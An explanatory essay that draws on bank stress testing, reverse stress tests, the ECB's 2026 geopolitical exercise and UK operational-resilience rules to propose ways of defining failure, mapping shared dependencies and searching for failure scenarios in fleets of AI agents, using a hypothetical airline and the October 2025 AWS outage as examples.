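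The case for disclosure is fair. The test helps determine how much capital a bank must hold, and holding more capital costs its shareholders money. A bank can't properly contest a calculation it can't see. Capital requirements have also changed a lot from year to year. Hintze (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, expects disclosure to make the test fairer and more effective. Outsiders may also find mistakes that the Fed's staff have missed.

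Comparability is a weaker argument for publishing the test's details in advance. Investors can compare banks because all of them face the same scenario and models, and they could still do so if the Fed released those details afterwards. But the Fed uses much the same models each year, so releasing them after one test amounts to releasing them before the next.

Barr argues against disclosure, comparing it to handing out exam questions in advance, and cites a case of gaming. In the late 2010s some banks bought "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn the banks would have had to keep renewing them at prices they could not afford. Supervisors eventually stopped the practice.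 The banks bought the hedges without having the full models, which suggests that a predictable type of scenario is enough to encourage gaming.

Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, adds that public comment may push requirements only downward, because banks will object to assumptions that raise their requirements and keep quiet about those that are too generous. Banks may also come to rely on the Fed's models instead of their own and crowd into the assets those models treat leniently, so that they all miss the same risks. Operators that all tuned their agents to one public benchmark would run a similar risk.

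### The 2025 proposals and the 2026 rules

In April 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed averaging each bank's stress test results over two years (Federal Reserve, 2025). In October it proposed to publish its models in full, change several of them and take comments on its scenarios every year. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), the Fed would publish draft scenarios by 15 October, allow at least 30 days for comments and publish the final version by 15 February.

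Barr calculated that three of the revised models would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, equivalent to some $115 billion of capital. According to the proposal, a new model of banks' revenue would largely offset this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model would rely on estimates from the banking industry.

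On 30 September 2026 the Fed adopted the changes by six votes to one (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍), on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives a fuller account. Barr cast the vote against. The final rules are close to the proposals, and averaging starts in 2028 so that it covers only tests whose models have been through public comment. Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. The Fed expects year-to-year swings in requirements to fall by about half, without a material change in their overall level.

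No bank has yet been tested under the new rules, so it is too early to know who is right. Barr had suggested an alternative in which the test would no longer be used to set capital requirements. Ordinary regulation would set the buffers instead, and supervisors would be free to change the scenarios without notice. Barr accepts that requirements would then be less closely fitted to each bank's risks.

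### Choosing one severe scenario in advance

A single fixed scenario can still be very useful to an agent evaluator. An operator that runs every new version of its agents through the same six-hour payment outage, at 6,000 tasks an hour, can see whether the fleet is getting better or worse. The load should be a fixed number, like the 10% unemployment rate in the Fed's scenario, because a scenario set at "twice last month's load" becomes easier after a quiet month.

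Passing a stress test is evidence only about the scenario tested, and making that scenario harsher may not reveal other weaknesses. A deeper recession with even lower interest rates would have made Silicon Valley Bank's bonds look better. Similarly, when a payment service is completely down, an agent gets a clear error and may stop. When the service is slow or returns yesterday's balances, the agent may keep retrying or act on wrong information, so a fault that seems milder can do more damage. Evaluators therefore need scenarios that differ in kind, not only in severity.

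Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size in two years while it waited for its first stress test. A fleet of AI agents can triple in a week, so an annual test makes less sense than one repeated whenever the fleet grows by a set amount, or the operator changes the model or connects a new tool.

People who know the scenario and the date can also prepare for the test instead of the disruption. A manager who expects an outage exercise on Tuesday can put 30 extra reviewers on shift that day, and the fleet will pass with staffing it never normally has. The simplest defence is to use the known scenario to compare versions and to keep other scenarios, and their dates, from the team that runs the fleet. Barr's proposal also suggests not letting those other tests decide whether a launch goes ahead, so that the team has less reason to argue for easy ones. That seems right for exploratory tests, but an operator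 that finds a serious failure in one should still delay the launch.

Keeping scenarios secret doesn't help supervisors find the ones nobody has thought of. The supervisors who tested Dexia knew that banks could lose their funding, and the Fed knew that interest rates could rise, but they left these possibilities out of the scenarios that counted toward the results. They started with a recession and worked out its effects, which gave them little reason to include either possibility.

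## Reverse stress tests: starting from the failure

A reverse stress test starts by assuming that a bank has failed and works backwards to what could have caused it. Suppose that in early 2011 Dexia's managers had assumed the bank could not repay its debts the following Monday, and had then tried to explain why. A sudden loss of short-term funding, which did bring the bank down that autumn, would have been a much better explanation than a deep recession, because losses on loans take months to build up.

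Supervisors turned to the method because bankers had tended to pick scenarios they already expected to survive. The Basel Committee's *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009) reports that before the financial crisis, scenarios that banks called severe typically produced losses of no more than a quarter's earnings. Risk managers who wanted harsher ones had trouble getting senior managers to agree, and boards often dismissed extreme or innovative scenarios as implausible.

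A bank that has to start from failure cannot submit a scenario that it survives. It can still submit a poor one, such as a catastrophe so unlikely that nobody needs to act on it, and this causes many of the difficulties with reverse testing.

### The rules since 2009

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then regulated British banks and insurers, proposed requiring reverse stress tests in a 2008 consultation. It issued final rules in December 2009 and gave firms 12 months to comply, as Langton (2009) reported in *FSA introduces reverse stress testing requirement*. *Reverse stress testing* (2010), in the PRA Rulebook, required a firm to run tests "that test its business plan to failure". The firm had to identify circumstances that would make the plan unviable, assess how likely they were, and address the risk if it was unacceptably high by the firm's own standards.

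The FSA defined failure as the point at which the market loses confidence in a firm and the firm can no longer carry on its business. Trading partners might refuse to deal with it, or shareholders might refuse to invest more. This can happen well before the firm has used up its capital, so the definition covers cases like Dexia that a capital ratio did not. A fleet of agents can also fail in this sense if customers or staff stop relying on it, even while every agent is still running.

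In *Reverse stress-testing surgeries* (2011), the FSA answered firms' questions about the exercise. It said a scenario counts only if the firm still fails after doing everything it currently could to save itself. The firm then works out how to strengthen those actions or what new ones it would need. If an operator plans to move its payment agents to a backup service during an outage, its testers therefore have to keep searching until they find a scenario that defeats the backup too.

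Firms could start from a cause, such as heavy lending to a risky industry, or from a later stage, such as a loss of revenue, and work out the rest of the scenario. The FSA expected them to start with many scenarios and narrow them down to the most threatening. It wanted both slow and sudden failures, within three to five years. It also accepted scenarios in which a firm was too cautious and lost its business to competitors. An agent fleet could fail this way if it escalated so many tasks that customers found it quicker to work without the fleet.

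The Basel Committee's 2009 principles, published seven months before the FSA's final rules, included reverse tests and defined them more broadly. A bank starts "from a known stress test outcome", such as insolvency, running out of cash or breaching a required capital ratio, and asks what events could cause it. The committee thought the method especially useful for new products that had never been through severe strain, and for business lines whose models showed an exceptionally good return for the risk. Many fleets of AI agents fit both descriptions, since they are new and score well on typical-day tests.

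The committee's example was a bank with large holdings of complex securities. Before the crisis, such a bank could have asked what would cause widespread losses on them. It could then have checked whether its hedges would still work when nobody wanted to trade and the firms on the other side of the contracts were in trouble. The committee also wanted a reverse test to include enough diagnostic detail to explain why the bank fails. For agents, this means logging each tool call, retry and escalation so that engineers can trace the failure to the decision that started it.

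The principles that replaced these in October 2018 are more general, so that they can apply across many banks and countries, according to Mondaq's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision publishes updated stress testing principles*. The European Banking Authority (EBA) issued more detailed guidelines for banks in the European Union the same year. Under these guidelines, a bank can start a reverse test from the point at which its business model becomes unviable, or at which the authorities would consider it "failing or likely to fail". The guidelines also connect reverse tests to recovery plans, in which a bank sets out how it would rescue itself.

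### The ECB's 2026 exercise

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area. It runs a test on a chosen theme in the years between the European Banking Authority's (EBA's) tests of banks across the European Union. In 2026 it ran a reverse stress test, a format that the accounting firm KPMG (2026) describes as a departure from earlier exercises. The ECB set the fall in capital, and each bank had to find a scenario that would cause it. A&O Shearman's *ECB to conduct geopolitical risk reverse stress test on supervised banks* (2025) contrasts this with the EBA's 2025 test, in which every bank faced the same scenario and their capital fell by different amounts.

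The theme was geopolitical risk. In a statement quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), the ECB said that political tensions, climate crises and other pressures were making the likelihood of extreme, low-probability events "unprecedentedly high". Nobody could predict which of these events would come next, so there was good reason not to choose one scenario for 110 banks.

Each bank had to find a scenario that would cut its capital ratio by at least 300 basis points (3 percentage points), for example from 10% to 7%. ECB Banking Supervision based the figure on the past 15 to 20 years, which include the global financial crisis and the euro area debt crisis. In the EU banking sectors that lost capital in a given year, the median fall was about 225 to 250 basis points. The ECB therefore considered 300 conservative but not excessively severe. About 20% of the banks chose a higher target.

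This is a much milder outcome than the failure in the British rule. Large euro area banks have an average capital ratio of roughly 16%, so a typical bank would still have about 13% and be in no immediate danger. A common target of this size keeps the exercise within what banks' models can handle, but a bank could reach it with a fairly ordinary recession and never consider what would put it out of business. An agent operator faces the same choice when deciding whether "failure" means that waiting times double or that nobody gets an answer.

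A bank could name up to five events that set off its scenario. It then traced their effects through three channels, each of which has a rough equivalent for agents:

| Channel | Effect on a bank | Equivalent for a fleet of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Financial markets | Investors become nervous, asset prices fall and borrowing costs more | Demand for AI models surges, and the provider tightens its rate limits |
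| Real economy | Trade or energy supplies falter, and borrowers cannot repay | Customers' plans fall through, and they send more requests and harder ones |
| Safety and security | War, sabotage or a cyberattack does direct damage | An attack or a power cut disables the agents' tools |

Banks used their own models to estimate how much income they would lose from these effects and how much they would lose on loans and investments. They also reported how the scenario would affect their supply of cash, which operations it might disrupt and how they would respond.

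The ECB let banks assume that central banks would change interest rates, but not that governments would provide new support. It reasoned that a prudent bank should not count on an extraordinary rescue. A test of Dexia that assumed the government guarantees it later received would have revealed little wrong with the bank. Likewise, an agent operator should not assume that its AI provider will supply extra capacity in an emergency unless the contract guarantees it.

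### What the banks came up with

Banks most often started their scenarios with military conflict, disrupted supply chains, sanctions, a loss of economic confidence, political instability or cyberattacks. About a quarter mentioned a conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Some scenarios were recessions, while others combined a weak economy with high inflation. Interest rates rose in some and fell in others, and the main damage came from either unpaid loans or lower interest income.

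A single official scenario, such as the Fed's, cannot cover this range. Two fleets of agents built on the same AI model may also need different scenarios, because one might depend on staff who approve payments and the other on a slow database.

ECB Banking Supervision judged that most banks had estimated the losses from their scenarios sensibly. In scenarios with a military conflict, for example, bad loans rose sharply in farming, hotels and restaurants, whereas cyberattacks strongly affected manufacturing and transport. But some simulations had no clear connection to the bank's most important and vulnerable loans. A company whose coding agents all depend on one code repository would make the same mistake if it tested them only for a shortage of computing power.

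In some simulations, loan losses oddly fell during the crisis. Some banks also appeared too optimistic about expanding their business in a downturn, which would have supported their income. An agent operator would make the equivalent error by assuming that the fleet will finish its usual number of tasks while half of its tools are down.

The weakest part was the connection between solvency (whether a bank has enough capital to absorb its losses) and liquidity (whether it has enough cash to pay what it owes on time). Supervisors measure liquidity with the liquidity coverage ratio, which divides a bank's cash and easily sold assets by the net amount it would expect to pay out over 30 days of stress. The minimum is 100%. The median in the exercise fell from 186% to 163% over a year. Several banks projected no meaningful strain on their cash despite the large loss of capital, and some showed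 no change in their supply of foreign currency.

That is hard to believe, because people who hear that a bank is losing money tend to withdraw their deposits, as Silicon Valley Bank's customers did. Mistakes and delays in a fleet of agents can similarly make each other worse, since customers who get wrong answers come back and lengthen the queue. A test that scores accuracy and waiting times separately will therefore miss part of the harm.

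The ECB also asked banks which operations might break down. In response, 86 banks listed cyberattacks, and 57 of those ranked them as the main disruption. Several of the 24 banks that did not list them had included attacks on outside infrastructure in their scenarios but counted the damage elsewhere, mostly as loan losses. An agent tester should also include a cyberattack, and record its effects on tools, data and staff together so that none of them is counted under another category.

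Only 44 banks named disruption at an outside service provider, which looks low when so many of them rent computing from the same few companies. The FSA had planned in 2011 to look across firms' submissions for such shared causes, and gave the failure of one provider with many clients as its example. A bank cannot easily do this alone, because it does not know who else depends on its suppliers. An agent operator has the same problem, since it can list its AI provider as a risk but cannot see how many other companies would be asking that provider for help on the same day.

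None of these disruptions counted toward the 300 basis points. Banks therefore did not have to work out how large an outage would do that much damage, even though most thought one was likely to accompany the crisis. For agents, outages should count toward the failure threshold, because an operator usually loses service long before it loses much money.

### Rescue plans that get in each other's way

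Most of the banks' planned responses looked reasonable one bank at a time. The shares of banks planning some of the main ones were:

| Planned response | Share of banks |
|---|---|
| Restore computer systems and strengthen them against attack | 74% |
| Suspend dividends or cut other payouts | 59% |
| Reduce or stop new business | 50% |
| Sell loan portfolios or other assets | 40% |
| Raise new capital | 22% |

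In a crisis, many banks would try the same things at once. If 40% of them try to sell loans in the same month, buyers will pay less, and some banks may not find a buyer. ECB Banking Supervision considered some banks' plans too optimistic for this reason. It considered others too optimistic because they relied on raising capital in a bad market or selling loans at ambitious prices. A bank can cut its dividend whatever other banks do, but the ECB warned that some banks may not have thought through how investors would react. If half of the banks reduced new business at the same time, they would probably deepen the recession.

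The Basel Committee gave much the same warning in 2009, when it told banks to check whether their protections would work if many institutions relied on them at the same time. The problem has lasted because each bank writes its plan separately, and each plan seems sensible on its own. Similarly, if a thousand agents lose a tool and all switch to the same backup, they can overload it within minutes. Estimating this effect requires a simulation in which everyone reacts at once, which a bank running its own reverse test doesn't have.

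### When only an extreme scenario causes failure

Banks needed shocks of very different sizes to reach the same target. The ECB compared each shock to a variable, such as house prices or unemployment, with that variable's historical record. When a bank needed a shock beyond what is statistically plausible, the supervisors reasoned that the bank might have little risk or its model might respond too weakly to shocks.

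A simplified example shows why the result alone cannot settle this. Assume that a bank's capital ratio falls in proportion to the economy. Then:

fall in GDP needed = 3 percentage points ÷ points of capital lost for each 1% fall in GDP

A bank that loses 0.5 points of capital for each 1% fall in GDP reaches the target when GDP falls by 6%. A bank that loses only 0.2 points reaches it when GDP falls by 15%, nearly twice the fall in the Fed's 2025 scenario. If the 0.2 figure is right, the second bank is very safe. But if its model is wrong and the true figure is also 0.5, it will still report that it can withstand any fall smaller than 15%, even though it is no safer than the first bank.

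Someone has to look inside the model to tell the two apart. The ECB examined how strongly loan losses and interest income responded to changes in the economy, and found some responses that were unusually large or small or went in the wrong direction. The Basel Committee had advised supervisors in 2009 to question a bank's method whenever a test's effects seemed unrealistically low. Running the model on a past crisis is another good check, although it is less informative for a bank whose business has since changed.

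An operator can check a simulator of its agents more directly. The help desk from earlier has ten staff who can answer 120 requests an hour and normally receive 60. Failure means 100 customers waiting longer than two hours. If the simulator shows this happening only at 20 times the normal load, its threshold is too high, because at three times the normal load 180 requests arrive each hour, the queue grows by 60 an hour, and the desk fails within eight hours. The simulator has probably left out the limit on staff, perhaps by giving every escalation an instant answer. The tester could confirm this by setting the number of staff to zero and checking whether the fleet still copes while continuing to escalate.

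A report that "no plausible scenario causes failure" deserves little weight until the tester has shown that the simulator can produce failures when it should. People usually worry that a stress test's scenario was too mild, but in a reverse stress test, a very harsh scenario can be a sign of a bad model.

### Supervision without a pass mark

Every bank in the 2026 exercise was supposed to reach the target, so no bank could pass by avoiding it. Supervisors instead discuss each bank's weaknesses with its managers. Poor work can count against a bank when supervisors assess its governance in their regular review, which could raise its Pillar 2 requirement, the binding extra capital they set for each bank. The results will not change its Pillar 2 guidance, a further cushion that supervisors expect but do not legally require. To save work, the ECB let the exercise replace a reverse test that banks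 would otherwise have had to submit in 2026.

The FSA had taken a similar position. Firms asked why it wanted the tests if they would not affect capital. It answered that it wanted to understand what firms saw as their weaknesses and how they were dealing with them. The results could lead to higher capital requirements only if they exposed wider shortcomings in how a firm managed its risks.

This arrangement makes banks less reluctant to report alarming findings, but it also weakens their incentive to search hard. A risk department could submit a standard recession scenario every time. The British rule partly addressed this by letting the FSA require specific fixes when a firm's own measures were inadequate and its failure would threaten the FSA's objectives. An agent operator could judge its testers by the weaknesses they find and its engineers by how many they fix, without giving the fleet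 an overall score.

### What a found scenario is worth

Results from different banks are not comparable. If one bank loses 300 basis points in a war and another loses the same amount in a trade dispute, the results don't show which is stronger. This matters less because the EBA's common scenario can be used to rank banks in other years. The ECB also warned against comparing the exercise with the EBA's tests, which use stricter assumptions, such as a balance sheet that stays the same size. An agent operator can also use both kinds of test, by adding each scenario that a reverse test finds to the fixed set it runs on every new version.

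It is more troubling that reverse stress tests depend on the participants' imagination. The conflicts that banks named most often, such as further escalation in Ukraine and tensions over Taiwan, were already familiar. Starting from the failure may prompt better questions, but people still have to think of the answers. Asking more people helps. According to the Basel Committee, lenders at some banks were cutting back on risky American mortgages before the financial crisis, while traders remained optimistic about securities backed by the same kind of loans. A test that brought the two groups together would have had a better chance of finding the problem. For agents, the equivalent is to include the staff who answer escalations, because they may know about failures that the engineers have never seen.

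Search algorithms can also try combinations of events that no person would suggest. But neither people nor algorithms can find a failure that the model cannot represent. For example, a bank cannot discover a bank run by searching a model that leaves out withdrawals.

Reverse stress tests also don't show how probable the scenarios they find are. The FSA let firms rank scenarios by likelihood instead of estimating probabilities, which the Basel Committee considered unreliable because the statistical relationships behind them tend to break down under stress. Ranking is reasonable when fixes are cheap, because the firm can start with the most likely scenario. It fits less well with the FSA's rule that firms act when the risk of failure was unacceptably high, because a ranking does not show whether the most likely scenario will happen once in ten years or once in ten thousand.

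Part of the difficulty goes away if the bank stops treating the scenario as a forecast. Any detailed scenario is very unlikely to happen exactly as written, but many scenarios may lead to failure in the same way. Dexia's managers needed to notice that anything that frightened their lenders could leave them without cash, rather than know the odds of a Greek default in a particular month. If a tester finds that a storm combined with a faulty software update brings down a fleet, it is useful to ask next what else could disable the same two tools.

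## Defining failure and listing what the agents share

Before testers can look for scenarios that break a fleet of agents, they have to define failure and list what all the agents depend on. The ECB could give 110 banks the same 300-point target because every bank reports a capital ratio. Agents have no common measure, so each operator must choose its own.

British financial regulators' rules on operational resilience, which cover interrupted services rather than lost capital, include a good method for this. A hypothetical airline shows how the method could work for agents.

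### An airline that passes two tests and fails the third

The airline's agents rebook passengers whose flights it has cancelled. They normally handle 1,000 contacts an hour and escalate 2% of them, which sends 20 cases an hour to staff who can clear 120.

A tester first raises contacts to 5,000 an hour, as a storm might. The tester then returns traffic to normal and raises the escalation rate to 10%, as might happen if the agents lost their seat data. Each test produces 100 escalations an hour, so the airline passes both, but the two changes together produce 500 an hour.

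| Escalations per hour | 2% escalated | 10% escalated |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 contacts | 20 | 100 |
| 5,000 contacts | 100 | 500 |

The backlog after each hour is:

backlog = max(0, previous backlog + new escalations − escalations cleared)

*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), which simulates teams of people and coding agents, uses the same formula. At 500 escalations an hour, the backlog grows by 380 an hour and reaches 1,140 after three hours. If conditions then return to normal, 20 new escalations still arrive each hour, so the staff reduce the backlog by only 100 an hour and need 11.4 hours to clear it.

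The calculation assumes that staff always work at the same speed, which may be optimistic. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that human help could make up for the limits of an AI agent's abilities but took extra time. The airline should therefore base its figure of 120 an hour on the cases that agents escalate, preferably measured on a bad day, because easier cases would make the figure too high.

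### Impact tolerances

The PRA, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, requires firms to identify their important business services. Each one delivers a specific outcome to an identifiable user outside the firm. Payroll doesn't qualify on its own, but an internal step, such as a risk department's approval of a trade, counts if the service can't run without it. The airline's service is getting stranded passengers onto another flight, and it includes the staff who take over hard cases.

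For each service, the firm sets an impact tolerance, which is the most disruption it can tolerate. The tolerance always includes a length of time and may also include a volume. A firm might decide that a service must not run below a certain percentage of its normal capacity for more than a set number of hours. To find the limit, the firm can imagine an outage of a given length, judge the harm, and then consider longer outages until the harm becomes unacceptable.

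The PRA tells firms to ignore the cause and probability of a disruption when they set the tolerance. This rule is helpful for agents too, because without it a manager who doubts that a storm and a data failure would ever coincide could argue for a looser threshold. Plausibility matters later, when firms test themselves against "severe but plausible" scenarios. The PRA also wants them to test some scenarios in which they expect to exceed the tolerance, which is similar to a reverse stress test.

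The tolerance depends on whose harm counts. The PRA is mainly concerned with the safety of firms and the financial system, while the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also considers "intolerable harm" to customers. In one of the PRA's examples, a firm that looks after investors' securities judges that an outage could harm customers after six hours and threaten the firm after eight. An airline could survive delays that ruin its passengers' trips, so it should base its tolerance on harm to passengers.

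Firms choose their own figures, so they could choose lenient ones. The FCA's *SYSC 15A Operational resilience* requires them to justify each figure in writing, have their board approve the document, and take account of peak demand. For example, a tolerance that an airline sets for an average Tuesday would be wrong for the day before a holiday.

Firms had until March 2025 to show that they could stay within their tolerances. A year later, the FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026) reported good progress, but said many firms would find it difficult to stay within them during a severe cyberattack or a major outage at an outside provider. The FCA based its review on firms' self-assessments, so firms could be less prepared than it reported.

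### Three thresholds for agents

Task accuracy is a poor threshold for failure because it doesn't measure harm. At 1,000 contacts an hour, a five-point fall in accuracy could add 50 clumsy emails or 50 wrongly cancelled tickets every hour.

The airline could use three thresholds instead, with invented figures:

| Harm | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Wait for a person | 360 cases are waiting, so the next passenger faces a three-hour wait |
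| Irreversible wrong actions | Ten passengers in a day lose seats that the airline cannot get back |
| Time to recover | Cases are still waiting eight hours after the disruption ends |

The permitted wait should depend on how long a person can still put things right. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed design for controlling agents, bases the time allowed for a human to respond to an escalation on how long the action stays reversible. Suppose the last spare seats of the day usually sell out about three hours after a mass cancellation. A passenger who reaches a person after that has to stay overnight. In the combined scenario, the airline crosses this threshold after 57 minutes.

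The limit on irreversible actions stops the airline from shortening its queue by letting agents guess. The PRA does not count a service as within tolerance if it keeps running on data nobody can trust, and it accepts that suspending a service sometimes does less harm than continuing it. Agents that sell seats from yesterday's data may keep the queue short but make the day's disruption much worse.

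Mistakes by overloaded staff should count as failures too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends inserting known errors into the approval queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch. Comparing the results at normal and heavy load would show whether the staff are reviewing 120 cases an hour or merely approving them.

A recovery threshold is necessary because harm can continue after its cause has ended. The airline's backlog takes 11.4 hours to clear after the disruption ends, so the airline fails this test as well.

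### Why one combined score hides failures

A single number that combines the three measures can rise even when the agents make more irreversible mistakes. Suppose the airline scores each measure out of 100 and averages them. On a bad day it gets 40 for waiting, 95 for avoiding irreversible mistakes and 45 for recovery, an average of 60. Engineers then tell the agents never to escalate. The scores for waiting and recovery rise to 100, but the score for avoiding irreversible mistakes falls to 20. The average rises to 73, although the agents are now cancelling tickets that a person would have saved.

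Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% could still have an excellent average score. They instead treat any worsening of their safety metrics as a separate constraint.

A single number makes it easier to rank versions of an agent and gives a search program something to maximize. The airline can get most of these benefits by searching for one kind of failure at a time and counting a breach of any threshold as a failure. It should keep the list of thresholds short, because with 30 it would breach one on most days and staff would learn to ignore the breaches.

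### Mapping what the agents share

The PRA also requires firms to map the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that support each important service. An agent operator can start with one task, such as rebooking a passenger, and list everything the agent needs at each step, then everything those things depend on. Anything listed in several places is a shared dependency.

| Shared dependency | How it could affect the whole fleet |
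|---|---|
| Model provider | An outage stops every agent, or an update changes how they all behave |
| Cloud region (data centres in one area) | Agents, tools and staff software fail together |
| Identity service (controls logins) | Neither agents nor staff can open the booking system |
| Rate limits | A bulk job uses up the allowance that all the agents share |
| Data feeds | Wrong seat data misleads every agent without causing an error |
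| Prompts and policies | A new fare rule makes every agent escalate the same cases |
| Human reviewers | Hard cases from every agent reach the same few people |

Outages at model providers are common. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, counted 709 disruptions lasting one to 24 hours at 17 providers from January 2025 to mid-October 2026. The average provider had one about every 16 days, and the disruptions lasted 3.6 hours on average.

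Wu also found that users depend on AI in different ways. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of Ethereum addresses releasing new trading programs fell to about two-thirds of the usual level, but programs already in use kept trading. The programs' developers used AI to write code, whereas the airline's agents need a model for every conversation. The map should therefore separate what the fleet needs to run from what engineers need to change it.

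Data feeds can fail for much longer without anyone noticing. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026), a study of 150 incidents, describes a company whose document search broke when a scheduled job changed the model used to index its files. The search kept returning documents, but they were irrelevant, and the AI system wrote fluent answers from them for nine days until a user complained. Slow tools are easier to notice. In eight of the study's ten timeout incidents, one slow tool cut the whole system's throughput by 60–80% within minutes.

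The robotaxis in San Francisco stopped partly because they all followed one confirmation rule. Operators may overlook such policies, and prompts, because they are only text. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of an industry group convened by British regulators extended risk management beyond the AI model to its prompts and the information it retrieves.

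Human reviewers belong on the map even if the operator hopes to need fewer of them. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in a speech quoted in FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action "is unlikely to be realistic". That seems right, and it makes the limit on how many cases reviewers can handle more important for those that still need a person.

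### Backups that fail together

To work out which failures the fleet can survive, testers need to know which combinations of failures would stop each component, as well as what it depends on. *Availability Analysis of Redundant and Replicated Cloud Services with Bayesian Networks* (2023) sets out these combinations in a fault tree for each component on the map. The airline's agents might stop if either the booking system or the identity service fails. If they can switch between two model providers, a model outage stops them only when both providers are down.

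The second provider is of little use if both rent servers in the same cloud region. *Icebergs in the Clouds* (2012) illustrated this problem with an application that keeps copies of its data at two companies that seem independent but both rely on a third. The application's owner can't see this shared dependence because the companies' business arrangements are private.

An operator can ask its providers where they run their services and who supplies them, but may not get a full answer. British authorities can oversee companies that they designate as critical to the financial system, which could include AI providers, but they had designated none by April 2026 (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). For now, operators have to do most of this checking themselves.

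### The AWS outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, two automated programs at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing company, tried to update the same internet address record. One was running unusually slowly and replaced a new version with an old one. The other then deleted the old version as out of date, leaving the record empty. Computers could no longer find DynamoDB, a database in northern Virginia that many other AWS services use.

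AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives the times at which customers began to have problems (all Pacific time):

| Service | First errors | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB database | 11:48 PM | None reported |
| Customer support cases | 11:48 PM | None reported |
| Temporary login credentials | 11:51 PM | 8:31 AM |
| Lambda, which runs customers' code | 11:51 PM | 7:04 AM |
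| Connect, which runs contact centres | 11:56 PM | 7:04 AM |

An airline could have run its agents on Lambda and had human staff take calls through Connect as a backup. Both would have had trouble within eight minutes of the database failure. Callers to companies using Connect heard busy tones or silence, and some contact-centre staff could not sign in.

Customers could not open support cases either, even though AWS had correctly moved its support site to another region. The site could cope if a system holding account details gave no response, but that system returned invalid responses, and the site locked out legitimate users. The original problem also affected some customers using other regions. For about an hour and a half, some customers of Redshift, a data analysis service, could not run queries anywhere in the world because a defect made Redshift rely on a login service in Virginia.

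Engineers restored the database's address by 2:25 AM, but the outage lasted until 2:20 PM. The system that manages AWS's servers had to reconnect to so many of them that its attempts expired before it finished, and each failure added more work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this and eventually limited incoming requests and restarted parts of the system. Delays in setting up new servers then caused errors in the automatic health checks on its load balancers, which distribute traffic. The checks removed working equipment from service, which caused the second wave.

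The original fault lasted less than three hours, but the recovery took nearly 12, much like the airline's backlog. A test that ended when the database came back would have missed most of the outage. The FCA now tells firms to consider outages like this one in their tests, so an operator would have trouble dismissing it as implausible.

### Finding shared causes in incident records

An operator may find similar connections in its own records. For each incident, it should note the service, location, start and end times, symptoms and cause, with all times in one time zone. It can then sort the incidents by start time and look for services that failed within a few minutes of each other.

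Some incidents will overlap by chance. If two services fail independently, the expected overlap is:

expected hours down together per year = hours A is down × hours B is down ÷ 8,760

If the airline's booking system and contact-centre software are each down for 20 hours a year, and the outages are independent, they should overlap for less than three minutes a year on average. A six-hour overlap is about 130 times that and a strong reason to look for a common cause. It doesn't prove there is one, since a busy day can overload two unrelated systems.

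Language models can do much of the reading. In *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports*, Chu, Ilager and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,000 reports from three cloud companies and tested six models on a hand-labelled sample. When given examples, the models extracted 91–96% of start times and 86–89% of end times correctly from AWS reports. Newer models may do better, but someone should still check the times in any suspicious cluster, because one error can create a false overlap or hide a real one. The start times of silent failures also need correcting, since a ticket opened after nine days of wrong answers puts the start nine days late.

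Records of past incidents don't show connections that have never failed. *BSODiag* (2025), a system for diagnosing large server outages, therefore combines pairs of failures from past outages with records of how the equipment is currently connected. The airline can do the same with its map. It could not have known about the faulty address updates at AWS, but it could have found out that its agents and contact centre both ran in Virginia.

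That discovery would also change the airline's queue calculation. A backlog of 360 cases means a three-hour wait only if staff can clear 120 an hour. If an outage raises the escalation rate to 10% and prevents half the staff from signing in, the remaining staff can clear only 60 an hour, and the same backlog means a six-hour wait. Even the 100 escalations an hour that the airline handled easily in its second test would then be more than the staff could clear.

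## Searching for the scenarios that cause the failure

The airline's tester made the fleet fail by combining two round numbers, five times the usual contacts and an escalation rate of 10%. Milder combinations also make it fail, and some are much more likely. To find them, the tester needs a measure of plausibility as well as the failure threshold, and a way to move from one scenario to a more plausible one.

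A formula can identify the scenarios that cause failure in a system as simple as the airline's queue. A simulator with real agents in it behaves differently on every run, so the tester needs programs that try many scenarios. Each kind of program can miss failures in its own way.

### The two search problems

Let r be a scenario, written as a list with one number for each condition that can change, such as the volume of contacts. L(r) is the harm the scenario causes, and D(r) is its distance from ordinary conditions, so a larger D means a less plausible scenario.

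A tester can fix the plausibility first. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, set a limit, k, and look for the worst outcome within it:

maximize L(r), subject to D(r) ≤ k

A reverse stress test fixes the harm instead. The tester sets the failure threshold, ℓ, and looks for the most plausible scenario that reaches it:

minimize D(r), subject to L(r) ≥ ℓ

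*Multivariate stress scenarios and solvency* (McNeil and Smith, 2012), which is about insurers, calls the answer to the first problem the "least solvent likely event". *Multivariate Stress Testing for Solvency* (McNeil, 2012) calls the answer to the second the "most likely ruin event".

The two problems are closely linked. If the nearest failure lies at distance 2.6, the first search finds a failure if and only if k is at least 2.6. The reverse version probably suits an agent operator better, because it is easier to explain to a board why 360 waiting passengers is too many than why k should be 2.6.

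### Measuring distance from an ordinary day

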